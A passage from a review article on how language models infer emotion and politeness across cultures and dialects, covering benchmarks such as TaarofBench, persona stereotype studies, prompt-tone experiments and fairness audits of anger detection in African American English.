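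The Chinese accounts were the hardest for all six models, and some of the published errors involve culture. One student felt angry that South Korea had won more gold medals than China at an Asian games. Another was disgusted by girls who "dressed up like Americans". GPT-4o answered "joy" to both under all five personas that Turdubaeva and Lee show, none of them Chinese. But the prompt asked what the persona would feel, while the "correct" answer was what the student felt, and an Australian has no particular reason to mind a South Korean victory.

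A Chinese persona should fix that, and it helped somewhat in the four larger models, where it raised accuracy on the Chinese accounts 2 to 5 points above the average for all personas. It lowered accuracy slightly in the two small models. Other errors seem to come from ordinary ambiguity. For example, a student who kicked a chair "to express my anger" had reported guilt, but GPT-4o answered "anger".

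Turdubaeva and Lee describe Zambian accounts as consistently hard too. The evidence for this is weaker, since Zambia ranked second to last, or tied for second to last, for only three models, and usually by a point or so. Malawi, which borders Zambia, was the easiest country, or tied for easiest, for four models and the second hardest for Claude. The ranking also does not favour Western countries. GPT-4o labelled accounts from Malawi, Honduras and India more accurately than accounts from the United States, Australia or Sweden.

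When Turdubaeva and Lee told DeepSeek-V3 where the writer came from, the average for each country moved by a point at most, and the score for China stayed at 63%. They still recommend that systems infer a user's culture from signals such as location and language, though their experiment gives little reason to think this would improve accuracy.

### How other emotions turn into sadness

Recall and precision show why sadness dominated the errors. Recall is the share of sad accounts that the model labelled sad, and precision is the share of its "sadness" labels that were right. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of accounts the model labelled sad to accounts whose writers had reported sadness.

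For sadness, Mistral had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.39, so it used the label about 2.4 times as often as it should have. GPT-4o (0.89 and 0.56) used it about 1.6 times as often as it should have, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.73 and 0.71) used it at about the right rate. In some models, this overuse reduced recognition of anger the most, and GPT-4o recognised only half of the angry accounts.

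The dataset's design makes this more likely. The survey asked each student for an event that went with a named emotion, so any account given in answer to the question about anger is labelled "anger". A student whose parents believed someone else's insults could well have been both angry and hurt. A model that must give one word will often output "sadness", which fits almost any bad event.

Even so, an assistant that mislabels anger as sadness may console someone who wants to complain about an injustice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite error on CEDAR, where it overused the label "anger". Whether a model leans towards anger or sadness depends on the model and the material, so neither tendency can count as a general bias of language models.

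### Personas and stereotypes

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, used the same survey to study the personas themselves. They gave GPT-4o mini and three small open models personas of 110 nationalities and asked which emotion each persona would feel in each of 7,665 events. Every persona received the same events, so any difference in answers between nationalities had to come from the country's name or from chance.

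The models assigned shame more often to personas from Asia and the Pacific, and fear, joy and disappointment more often to personas from Africa. For a big fight with parents, Gemma assigned anger to the American persona and sadness to the Zambian one. Some explanations were blatantly stereotyped. For an argument with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 3B assigned shame to a Chinese persona, citing Confucian values, and anxiety about the relationship to an American one. It also refused to answer more often for some countries, and for North Korea it sometimes refused even when the event was a father's return home after a long illness.

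These associations did not make the models accurate. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the models' answers with what people from 16 countries had reported, the models identified 34% of the Chinese accounts of shame and 65% of the Malawian ones. For Zambia, the models struggled mainly with disgust, which they identified 31% of the time, the lowest rate of any country. This may help to explain why Turdubaeva and Lee found Zambian accounts difficult, although the two teams used different models. Accuracy for joy was at least 85% in every country.

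Models can also misjudge how Americans express emotion. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with a survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The survey distinguished engaging emotions, which tie people together (such as friendly feelings and guilt), from disengaging ones, which set a person apart (such as pride and anger). European Americans expressed the disengaging emotions more strongly, and Latin Americans the engaging ones. The models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, rated the same emotions on the same scale under American, Mexican and Chilean personas. All six reversed the survey's finding for European Americans, rating them as expressing engaging emotions more strongly.

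If models simply treated American norms as the standard, they should have got this group right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest a link to sycophancy, because developers train assistants to be warm and agreeable. On that account, models default to the manner of a polite assistant, which differs from how Americans behave. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but a shortage of American training text would fit the result less well.

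The models' answers were also too uniform. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of points that respondents used on the six-point scale:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i. N ranges from 1, when everyone gives the same rating, to 6, when the ratings spread evenly over the scale. For people, N was about 5 in all three countries. For the models, it averaged 2.8 with the American persona and about 3.3 with the Mexican and Chilean ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not consistently improve accuracy.

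The prompt language mattered here too. The researchers scored each model out of eight, adding a point for every human pattern it reproduced and subtracting one for every pattern it reversed. With the Mexican and Chilean personas, the models scored between 1 and 4 when prompted in Spanish and between 2 and 6 when prompted in English. In CuLEmo, Spanish was the only local language that usually gave better results than English, so Spanish may work better for some tasks than for others.

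### From events to tone

None of these benchmarks directly measures how a model reads a user's tone. A question about failing to tip a waiter involves no user. In CEDAR, a Llama model rewrote every scenario in the second person and removed phrases that openly expressed emotion, so that other models had to infer the feeling from the situation. This is sensible for a test of cultural knowledge, but it removes much of what a real user would supply. The survey accounts come from real people, but many are bare summaries, such as "Failing in an exam because of laziness".

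Translation removes more, such as the difference between a German writing the familiar *du* to a colleague and the more distant *Sie*, since English has "you" for both. The survey accounts passed through English in this way. CuLEmo and CEDAR were translated from English, so their Japanese or Hindi has whatever level of politeness the translation system produced. Native speakers rated a sample of CEDAR's translations above 9 out of 10 for both accuracy and fluency, but a sentence can score that high and still differ from how a Japanese person would have put it.

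The benchmarks are better evidence of how models infer emotion from situations than from tone. Users often tell an assistant what happened without saying how they feel, so the model has to know what such an event means where they live. The evidence that models do this unevenly across cultures is fairly strong, because they had trouble with Indian labels in one benchmark, Japanese labels in another and Chinese accounts in a third. The pattern is too irregular to show that models treat one culture's norms as the standard.

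The persona experiments are further from ordinary use, because companies rarely tell an assistant to be Zambian, and how a model portrays a Zambian doesn't show how it would read a message from a real one. Audits of distress ratings are closer to ordinary use when they assign an identity to the writer instead of the model. The persona results are a warning mainly for developers who plan to correct cultural errors by adding the user's nationality to the prompt, because doing so also introduces the stereotypes.

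A direct test of tone would need messages that people in several countries wrote to an assistant in their own words, and a private record of how each writer felt. Benchmarks of politeness and indirect speech partly fill this gap because they test wording.

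## Tests of whether models understand politeness and indirect speech

An Iranian taxi driver who tells a passenger "Be my guest this time" normally expects the passenger to insist on paying. The offer is taarof, a Persian custom of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and turn down things they may want. Taarof is hard for any system that infers feelings from wording to interpret, because someone who refuses an offer may want to accept it.

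### Taarof

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of taarof. It has 450 role-play scenarios, each with a setting, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model has to reply in character. Custom calls for taarof in about 70% of the scenarios, such as one where an employee should at first decline the boss's offer of coffee. In the rest, taarof would be out of place, as when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and the chief executive ought to try it.

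The team took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and native speakers checked it. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation. In a sample of 50 replies, its verdict matched a human's 94% of the time. For comparison, 11 native speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learn a language at home in another country) and 11 non-Iranians each answered 30 scenarios.

| Who answered | Correct when custom calls for taarof | Correct when taarof is out of place |
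|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. In situations that called for taarof, they scored 40 to 48 points below native speakers and no better than people who didn't know the custom.

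Prompting in Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 points, DeepSeek V3's from 36.6% to 68.6%, and those of the two Llama models by 11 to 13 points. The larger models had evidently learned much more about taarof than they used in English, and mentioning Iran in the English prompt made almost no difference to their scores. On the CuLEmo emotion benchmark, by contrast, English prompts usually did better. Picking an emotion label is a different task from taking part in a conversation, where a Persian prompt may elicit Persian conversational habits. The lower English scores are the relevant ones for Iranians who write to an assistant in English.

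The models sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. GPT-4o correctly turned down a female co-worker's offer of lunch, but explained that sharing food was inappropriate given their genders, though no such rule applied. All five models also did better when the user was a woman, by about 13 points in GPT-4o's case.

One of the human answers shows how taarof can lead to a misread emotion. A host who has already offered chocolate several times says "I won't take no for an answer" as a gesture of hospitality. A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" TaarofBench can't show whether models make the same mistake, because the models weren't asked how the speaker felt. But if an assistant offers to look for a counsellor and an Iranian user who is following the custom says there is no need, that first refusal is weak evidence of whether they want help.

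Models can learn taarof. Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 and tested it on 105 scenarios kept out of the training set. Where custom called for taarof, its accuracy rose from 37% to 59% after training on good replies, and to 79% after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse reply. Just putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised it to 58%. Accuracy didn't fall on the other 27 scenarios, which suggests that the model hadn't simply learned to refuse everything, a strategy that could produce most of the gain. With preference training, accuracy on those scenarios rose from 63% to 70%, but that is only two more correct answers. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

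*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench covers too narrow a practice to measure cultural alignment in general. That is true, but finding out whether models recognise a particular ritual requires a narrow test.

General measures of politeness are a poor substitute for tests of specific cultural norms. Polite Guard, an open classifier from Intel, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, yet only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. For example, accepting a gift with warm thanks breaks those expectations, though most standards would count it as polite. Politeness in Korean is also hard to judge because verb endings mark levels of formality. In *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, language models acting as judges confused two neighbouring levels, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, until the researchers added a rule that checks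 the endings. A system that makes this mistake will also have trouble noticing when a Korean user suddenly becomes stiff or curt.

### The models' own manners

The three predictions from politeness research assume a model that has learned mainly the norm of hedged requests. Models' own writing provides some indirect evidence about this assumption. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), 156 people and three models gave feedback in English on work such as a presentation. The instructions stated how much the speaker really liked the work, from zero to three hearts, and usually whether the aim was to inform, be kind or do both.

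When their true opinion was good, people mostly stopped hedging and paid compliments, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B continued to hedge more than people did. Readers still preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons, but Zhao and Hawkins warn that people may take hedged praise as fainter than the writer intended. The result fits the assumption of a hedged norm but doesn't establish it, because a model could write in one style and still interpret others correctly.

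Models also alter the tone of other people's messages when they translate them. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from American English into Japanese. One prompt asked only for a translation, a second explained that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and a third added rules of Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers rated how appropriate the translations were on a seven-point scale, and the prompts averaged 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83, in that order. Both fuller prompts scored higher than the plain one, but the difference between those two could be chance. The raters saw no email by a Japanese writer for comparison, so it is hard to say how much better the translations could have been.

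The coders also compared the wording of the emails. Directness hardly changed between prompts, though each set contained only four to six relevant expressions, so a trend would have been hard to see. Other changes were clearer. For example, with the etiquette rules, the request for a deadline extension gained a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". The phrase is polite in a Japanese office, but it adds self-blame that the American writer never expressed. A company that translated messages before classifying them could therefore mistake the translator's courtesy for the user's guilt.

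### How a user's politeness affects the answer

Several studies with "tone" in their titles test whether rude or polite prompts get better answers, rather than whether models understand politeness. The largest is *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026). Its PLUM corpus has 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, written in five tones that range from friendly to insulting. Each of five models answered every prompt once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite conversation and once after a rude one, producing 22,500 prompt–response pairs.

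Automatic tools gave each answer eight scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as coherence, grammar, conciseness and lack of toxicity. The overall quality of response R to prompt P is their average:

Q(P, R) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / 8

The table averages the published results over the five models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Tone of the prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
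|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly ("Could you please help me understand…") | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but…") | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Plain command ("Explain…") | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Challenging ("Seriously? You don't already know…") | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Insulting ("You probably do not even understand…") | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that courtesy or directness works best in English, deference in Hindi and assertiveness in Spanish. Their statistical tests support only the claim about Spanish. The tone of the prompt had a significant effect in Spanish (p = 0.001) but not in English (p = 0.21) or Hindi (p = 0.49). In English, the earlier conversation affected the answers instead, and they were better after a polite one than after a rude one.

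Comparisons between the languages are even less reliable. The grammar score comes from a model trained on English sentences, and the readability score from a formula designed for English, so the lower Hindi and Spanish scores may reflect the tools more than the answers.

Studies of how tone affects accuracy also find modest effects. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very polite and very rude prompts mostly made no significant difference to how often three models answered exam questions correctly. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reports clear differences between models and acknowledges that its markers of politeness don't account for differences between cultures.

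None of this measures emotion inference. A model could infer that a user is furious and still explain quantum entanglement well, or give a worse answer to a rude prompt without inferring anything about the user's mood. PLUM's prompts also had no real feeling behind them, so there is no true emotion to check a model's inference against. The corpus does provide blunt and deferential prompts in three languages, which researchers could reuse to ask models how the writer feels.

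### How close the tests come to the three predictions

A direct test would hold the writer's feeling constant, vary only how directly the message is worded, and repeat this in several languages. No published study appears to have done this, though a few come close to part of the design.

The first prediction is that blunt writers will look angry. The nearest test is in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026), which compared emails written by learners of Japanese with versions that native speakers had reworded without changing the content. On a five-point scale, 1,536 Japanese raters scored the learners 0.57 lower on competence and 0.49 lower on warmth, which covered how approachable, trustworthy and considerate the writer seemed.

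Like the human raters, all six models rated the learners lower on both competence and warmth, though they were told nothing about the writers. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.62 for competence but only about 0.2 for warmth. Current models therefore judge a person's character partly from wording, as Jenny Thomas observed of human listeners in the 1980s, though they lowered their warmth ratings less than people did. The models' ratings also varied with the learners' first language, which had no significant effect on the human ratings.

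This does not directly test the prediction. Nobody asked whether the writer sounded annoyed, and the learners' emails differed from the rewritten ones in fluency and grammar, and perhaps also in directness.

More researchers have worked on the second prediction, that indirect writers will look calm. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) graded requests on a scale from the speech-act project of the 1980s. The scale runs from "Can you open the window?" through "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy". The study gave eight models 102 requests in English or Korean, each with a picture of the scene, and had them choose the speaker's intention from four options.

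| Type of request | English, all models | Korean, all models | English, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | Korean, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional ("Can you…?") | 80% | 77% | 93% | 100% |
| Strong hint | 85% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Mild hint | 45% | 50% | 70% | 75% |

The overall scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were 88% in English and 83% in Korean, and Kim and colleagues emphasise that models do worse in Korean. However, the Korean set contains a larger share of difficult items. If each type of request counts equally, the scores are 88% in English and 87% in Korean. Mild hints were the hardest type in both languages.

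When models made errors, they mostly interpreted the hint as a plain description of the scene. A system that did the same with a hinted complaint would interpret a reproach as a calm remark. But the test used requests, which people can make in any mood, and each level of directness used different sentences in different scenes.

Research on distress has produced similar findings. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models could handle explicit suicidal content but struggled with implicit expressions, mainly in English. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) went beyond English-speaking Western sources with 10,003 prompts that express distress or self-harm indirectly, many of them based on material from Singapore. It found that the same replies from five systems scored differently depending on whose idea of a good reply was the standard.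 Both studies show why indirect wording is difficult, but neither tests the prediction, because neither compares equally distressed people from communities that differ in directness.

The third prediction, that models will mistake ritual apology for guilt or distress, seems to be untested. TaarofBench includes ritual modesty, but it scores models on whether they produce it.

The missing experiment would need in-group readers, because directness should affect a model's estimate of anger by different amounts in different communities. In the earlier example of two communities, the writer was angry in 40% of blunt messages in the first and 14% in the second. For messages that weren't blunt, the figures were 5% and 7%. Bluntness should therefore raise the model's estimate of anger by 35 percentage points in the first community and 7 in the second. A model that raised its estimate equally in both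 might look fair, but it would be wrong about at least one of them.

The experimenter would also have to separate politeness from plain differences in meaning. British and American readers interpret words such as "quite" differently, but *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) found that differences in perceived politeness did not significantly help explain this (p = 0.60).

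### Asking before assuming

One possible correction is to have the model identify the writer's style and then discount it. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a step like this for medical advice. The model guesses a patient's communication style, such as "Hypochondriac", and then must judge from the symptoms how urgently the patient needs care. But the guess becomes part of the next question, so a patient from a community where people describe pain dramatically could be mislabeled at the start and keep that label.

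Zhong and Hachisuka (2026), in *PragAlign*, treat such guesses more cautiously. Their system helps people draft replies to messages. A first module labels each relevant detail as observed, inferred or unknown, to keep the system from treating a guess about the other person's attitude as fact. A second module then decides whether to go ahead or ask the user a question. It may ask only one, and only if the answer could change the reply.

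These tests did not cover emotion, but the same approach would apply. If a user writes, "The budget decision is missing. Add it," the assistant can see the command but can at most infer irritation, and it doesn't know how this person usually writes. It should add the decision whether or not the user is irritated, so it has no reason to ask. If the user writes, "Sorry, I'm hopeless, please don't waste your time on me," the words might express courtesy or despair. These call for different replies, so asking is worth the interruption.

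The evidence that PragAlign improves replies is thin. Nine Chinese speakers ranked three replies in each of ten scenarios, and PragAlign's came first 51% of the time, compared with 33% for a model given a general reminder about relationship, channel and tone, and 16% for a model given no special help. Three Japanese speakers ranked Japanese versions and showed no significant preference. When PragAlign asked a question, its reply could use the answer, which the other two methods never received, so some of its lead may come from this extra information rather than from handling uncertainty better.

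Emotion would be harder to ask about than the missing details in the cases Zhong and Hachisuka tried, such as a deadline or who else would read the message. People can usually state those plainly. Someone who apologises out of courtesy may also say "I'm fine" out of courtesy, and where custom calls for refusing at first, a system allowed to ask only once will get only the customary answer.

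## Fairness audits of emotion recognition by dialect and race

Fairness audits compare how a system treats different groups. The best-known audits of emotion recognition concern Black Americans and focus on anger, because a long-standing stereotype portrays Black people as angry. North Carolina State University's *Future Teachers More Likely to View Black Children as Angry* (2020) reports that trainee teachers were more likely to see anger in Black children's faces than in white children's, even when the children weren't angry. A model trained on people's labels or writing could learn the same bias.

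### Early audits

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested whether a person's name changes the emotion a system finds in a sentence. They wrote sentences such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and varied the name, using first names common among African Americans or European Americans. Fifty teams in a competition on emotion in tweets ran the sentences through their systems. Of the 46 systems that scored anger, 28 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with African American names and 7 to those with European American names. For joy, 30 of 45 systems gave higher scores to sentences with European American names.

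The differences were tiny, typically about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple baseline trained only on the competition's tweets showed a very slight bias in the opposite direction, so the other systems probably learned the stereotype from the outside text and word lists they used. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy* (2023) later found a similar association in larger pretrained models. Both studies varied the person a sentence was about, so they provide little evidence of how a system interprets messages that Black people write.

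Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial face-reading services. Rhue's summary in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, covers 400 portraits. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave two players with almost identical smile scores anger scores of 27% and 0.13%. Microsoft's gap disappeared as the smiles widened, but the gap in Face++ remained. Nobody asked the players how they felt, but comparing players with similar smiles makes it unlikely that a real difference in mood explains the results.

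Adding more photographs of Black people to the training data would not be enough to fix such errors. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) found in simulations that the racial balance of the training data had some effect on performance for each race but could not correct bias in the labels.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) also found a problem with labels. They trained classifiers on tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive language. One classifier flagged as offensive 46% of the tweets labelled inoffensive in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94% versus 88%), because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier usually flagged them. An audit of accuracy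 alone would have missed the bias. The 46% figure is probably too low, because a harmless tweet that the workers wrongly labelled offensive counts as a correct detection when the classifier flags it.

When Sap and colleagues told new workers the likely dialect of each tweet, the share of African American English tweets they considered offensive to anyone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Prompting them to think about the writer's likely race lowered it to 30.1%. Some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

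Toxicity tools measure offensiveness rather than emotion, but tools that score sentiment have a similar bias. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested both kinds on tweets, YouTube data and spoken interviews, and found that most were biased against African American English in most settings.

### Anger in Los Angeles tweets

In 2025, Rebecca Dorn and colleagues made the comparison for emotion itself. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, they collected 2.7 million tweets that people had posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. They scored each one for dialect density, a measure of how many features of African American English it contains:

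Dialect density = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

Each f is the tweet's score on one feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The features include common slang, the use of "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("She a nurse"). The measure is crude but seems to have some validity, because density correlated strongly with the share of African American residents in the writer's neighbourhood (r = 0.68).

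The team then sampled 875 tweets, about half of them with a density of at least 0.07. Annotators marked each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. For the dialect-dense tweets, the team used only labels from three in-group annotators, African Americans who speak the dialect. For the rest, which represented General American English (American English without noticeable ethnic or regional markers), it also used labels from nine other annotators.

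The table gives false positive rates for anger, judged against these labels, for the four models that performed best overall.

| Model | Average false positive rate for anger | Rate on African American English ÷ rate on General American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa GoEmotions | 15% | 2.3 |
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |

SpanEmo, a small emotion classifier popular with researchers, had the largest absolute gap. Its false positive rate rose from 25% on General American English to 60% on African American English. GPT-4o mini made fewer mistakes, but its average of 12% still implies roughly 7% on General American English and 20% on African American English. Latimer is a version of GPT further trained on material such as folk tales and community oral histories, but this training seems to have helped only slightly.

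The models also missed positive feelings. GPT-4o mini failed to detect joy four times as often in African American English, although its overall miss rate for joy was low. The results on sadness matter more for detecting distress. SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in African American English, and the other models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. This would fit the finding that language-based models predict depression poorly for Black Americans, but the sadness labels are questionable. The in-group annotators directly contradicted each other about sadness in 26 tweets, far more than for any other emotion, and the team labeled such tweets as sad.

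### Why swearing misleads the models

To find out which features of the dialect led to an "anger" label, Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each annotator, model and emotion:

Label = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₙfₙ + error

A large β means that the label changes a lot when the tweet contains that feature. Two features involve profanity. One is the n-word, which many African Americans use among themselves without hostility, and the other is "ass" as an intensifier or a kind of pronoun, as in "I divorced his ass" for "I divorced him". Sap and colleagues had already shown that software can badly misjudge this usage, with Google's Perspective tool rating "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

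Profanity influenced everyone's labels, but it influenced the outsiders and the models more than the in-group annotators. Averaged over the emotions, the effect of "ass" was 0.17 for in-group annotators, 0.21 for outsiders and 0.24 for models, and the effect of the n-word was 0.17, 0.29 and 0.20. The in-group annotators relied most on a grammatical feature, "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"), which had an effect of 0.29.

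Dorn and colleagues connect this to what linguists call augmentation, adding words to make a remark more entertaining. "Get out of bed" becomes "Get your lazy behind out of bed", which an outsider may hear as a scolding. As with blunt requests, a model that has learned how often calm people swear in one community will misjudge the emotions of people in another.

Profanity can't be the whole explanation, since all the dialect features together accounted for only 15 to 27% of the variation in the four models' anger labels. In-group annotators marked anger more often than out-group annotators did, though the two groups' rates didn't differ significantly for tweets with profanity. The groups also disagreed about which tweets were angry, and the models' anger labels agreed more with those of the out-group annotators.

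### How far the result holds

The study counts the n-word and "ass" towards dialect density, so swearing can put a tweet in the African American English half of the sample. This makes the role of profanity harder to judge, because some of the gap may be between tweets with and without profanity, whatever their dialect. Comparing the two halves' error rates separately for tweets with and without swearing would settle this.

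The labels are another weak point. Four of the twelve annotators also wrote the paper, so they presumably knew what it was testing. Of the dialect-dense tweets, 24% had only one annotator and the rest had two, compared with an average of 3.4 for the other tweets. If a lone annotator misses real anger, a model that detects it is marked as giving a false positive, so having so few annotators could exaggerate the errors on African American English. For anger the risk is moderate, because the in-group annotators agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.71, against 0.50 among outsiders).

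The different labelling rules for the two varieties probably narrowed the gap. In-group annotators saw more anger in General American English too, so if the team had used only their labels for both varieties, some of the models' false alarms on General American English would have counted as correct.

SpanEmo's 60% also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. They counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo's score for it was at least 0.05, which is very low, and a higher threshold would have reduced the false positives in both varieties. The ratio for GPT-4o mini doesn't depend on this threshold, so it is better evidence of a dialect gap than SpanEmo's more striking percentages.

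Slang has changed since 2014, and developers have replaced these models with far more capable ones. More recently, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested which adjectives ten models associate with speakers of different dialects. Nine of the ten showed elevated negative associations for African American English in a scenario about a neighbour, and all ten did in one about a roommate. The models came from several parts of the world, so the pattern isn't limited to American developers. The paper tested adjectives rather than anger labels, but its results make it less likely that the problem has gone away on its own.

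### From tweets to neighbourhoods

Dorn and colleagues also linked the full set of tweets to census data. Across neighbourhoods, predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (r = 0.27, the median across models) and fell with the share of white residents (r = −0.51). This analysis excluded GPT-4o mini and Latimer, which had processed too few tweets.

Like any difference in average scores, these correlations don't prove bias, but dialect errors alone could produce correlations like them. Suppose that 10% of the tweets in each of two neighbourhoods are angry, and that a model detects 90% of those. Among the tweets that aren't angry, 30% are in African American English in the first neighbourhood and 5% in the second. With SpanEmo's false positive rates, the model would label 41% of all tweets angry in the first neighbourhood and 33% in the second.

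Researchers have used social media to estimate well-being by region, and a health department that relied on those estimates might see hostility where people were joking. Failing to detect joy would lower a Black neighbourhood's score further. The same errors would also distort a company's analysis of its chat logs.

The figure of 0.27 is less reliable than the error rates in the labelled sample because some of the models behind it, including a small Llama and a small DeepSeek model, agreed with the human labels hardly better than chance. The stronger correlation with the share of white residents suggests that African American English isn't the only factor. Los Angeles has other dialects, such as Chicano English, which the study didn't measure.

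### When the model is told a person's race

A system can also learn a person's race directly, from a photograph or a description. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) asked four open models, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which emotion a person would mainly feel during each of 2,100 events. The events came from the same survey that Kamruzzaman had used to study national personas. The prompt conveyed race in words ("a Black male"), with one of 400 photographs of neutral faces, or with both.

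When prompts described the same events but named different races, the models chose anger about 34,300 times for Black people, roughly 40% more than the 24,600 times for Asian people. They chose shame most often for Asian people and guilt most often for white people.

Race had a smaller effect when only a photograph indicated it, even though the models could identify the person's race in 77% of the photographs. Skin tone still mattered somewhat. Among photographs of Black people, the models gave the most anger labels to those with the darkest skin.

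The totals don't show how the models differed. Gemma 3, for example, associated Black people mainly with betrayal and fear when the prompt named the race. The models also refused to answer about a million times, most often for Black people, and these refusals were not counted. The tests overstate statistical significance because Kamruzzaman and colleagues repeated each text-only prompt 50 times and treated the answers as separate observations.

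Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao (2022), in *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms*, compared text, audio and video and found the least bias with text alone, which seems to conflict with the 2025 audit. But the text in an emotion recognition system is normally what the person said, whereas in the 2025 audit it was a racial label. Users seldom state their race in a message, so audits of dialect are closer to ordinary chat. An assistant that remembers facts about its users could still bring a racial label into later conversations.

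### Other varieties of English

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the Los Angeles comparison with current models or measured false positive rates for anger in another dialect. Work on other varieties mostly measures overall accuracy. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey that describes the sentiment and sarcasm benchmark BESSTIE, reports that what models learn from English in countries where most people grow up speaking it carries over less well to countries where it is mainly a second language. This is particularly true for sarcasm, and a model that misses sarcasm can mistake a complaint for praise.

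*Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) used reviews posted in Australia, India and the United Kingdom, and found that sentiment classification performance differed by variety of English. It acknowledges that where someone posts is only a rough guide to the English they speak.

*Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026) is a benchmark for Nigerian Pidgin, which tens of millions of people speak. It sorts more than 550 examples into 16 categories, because standard emotion lists left out common Nigerian ones. "Hustle fatigue", for example, is exhaustion from a long economic struggle, as in "I no fit shout again". "Forming" means deliberately acting unconcerned, so a model that labels it "calm" would mistake the act for the speaker's real feeling.

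The benchmark also shows that words alone may reveal little about a speaker's emotion. "You don try well well" expresses celebration when someone becomes the first graduate in the family, sarcasm when a mechanic has damaged a customer's car, and contempt when a politician has broken campaign promises. The emotion test gives the model only the utterance, not the situation, so even a fluent speaker would have to guess the emotion behind a phrase like this. Okoye has so far tested only GPT-5.5, on 16 examples, which is far too few to estimate an error rate.

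*How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* reports no significant difference between English and Danish sentences, or between age groups, for a speech model trained on English podcasts. The researchers had expected the model to suit English sentences better.

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that people who write English as a second language look angry to sentiment software. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) compared feedback that 287 native and 187 non-native English speakers wrote for fellow students. On a scale from −1 to 1, the non-native speakers' comments scored 0.465 on average and the native speakers' 0.413. The non-native speakers may have liked the work more, or they may have taken more care to sound polite, as House's German learners did when they apologised in English. If politeness explains the difference, sentiment software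 would tend to miss dissatisfaction among non-native speakers.

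## Audits of how models judge the severity of distress

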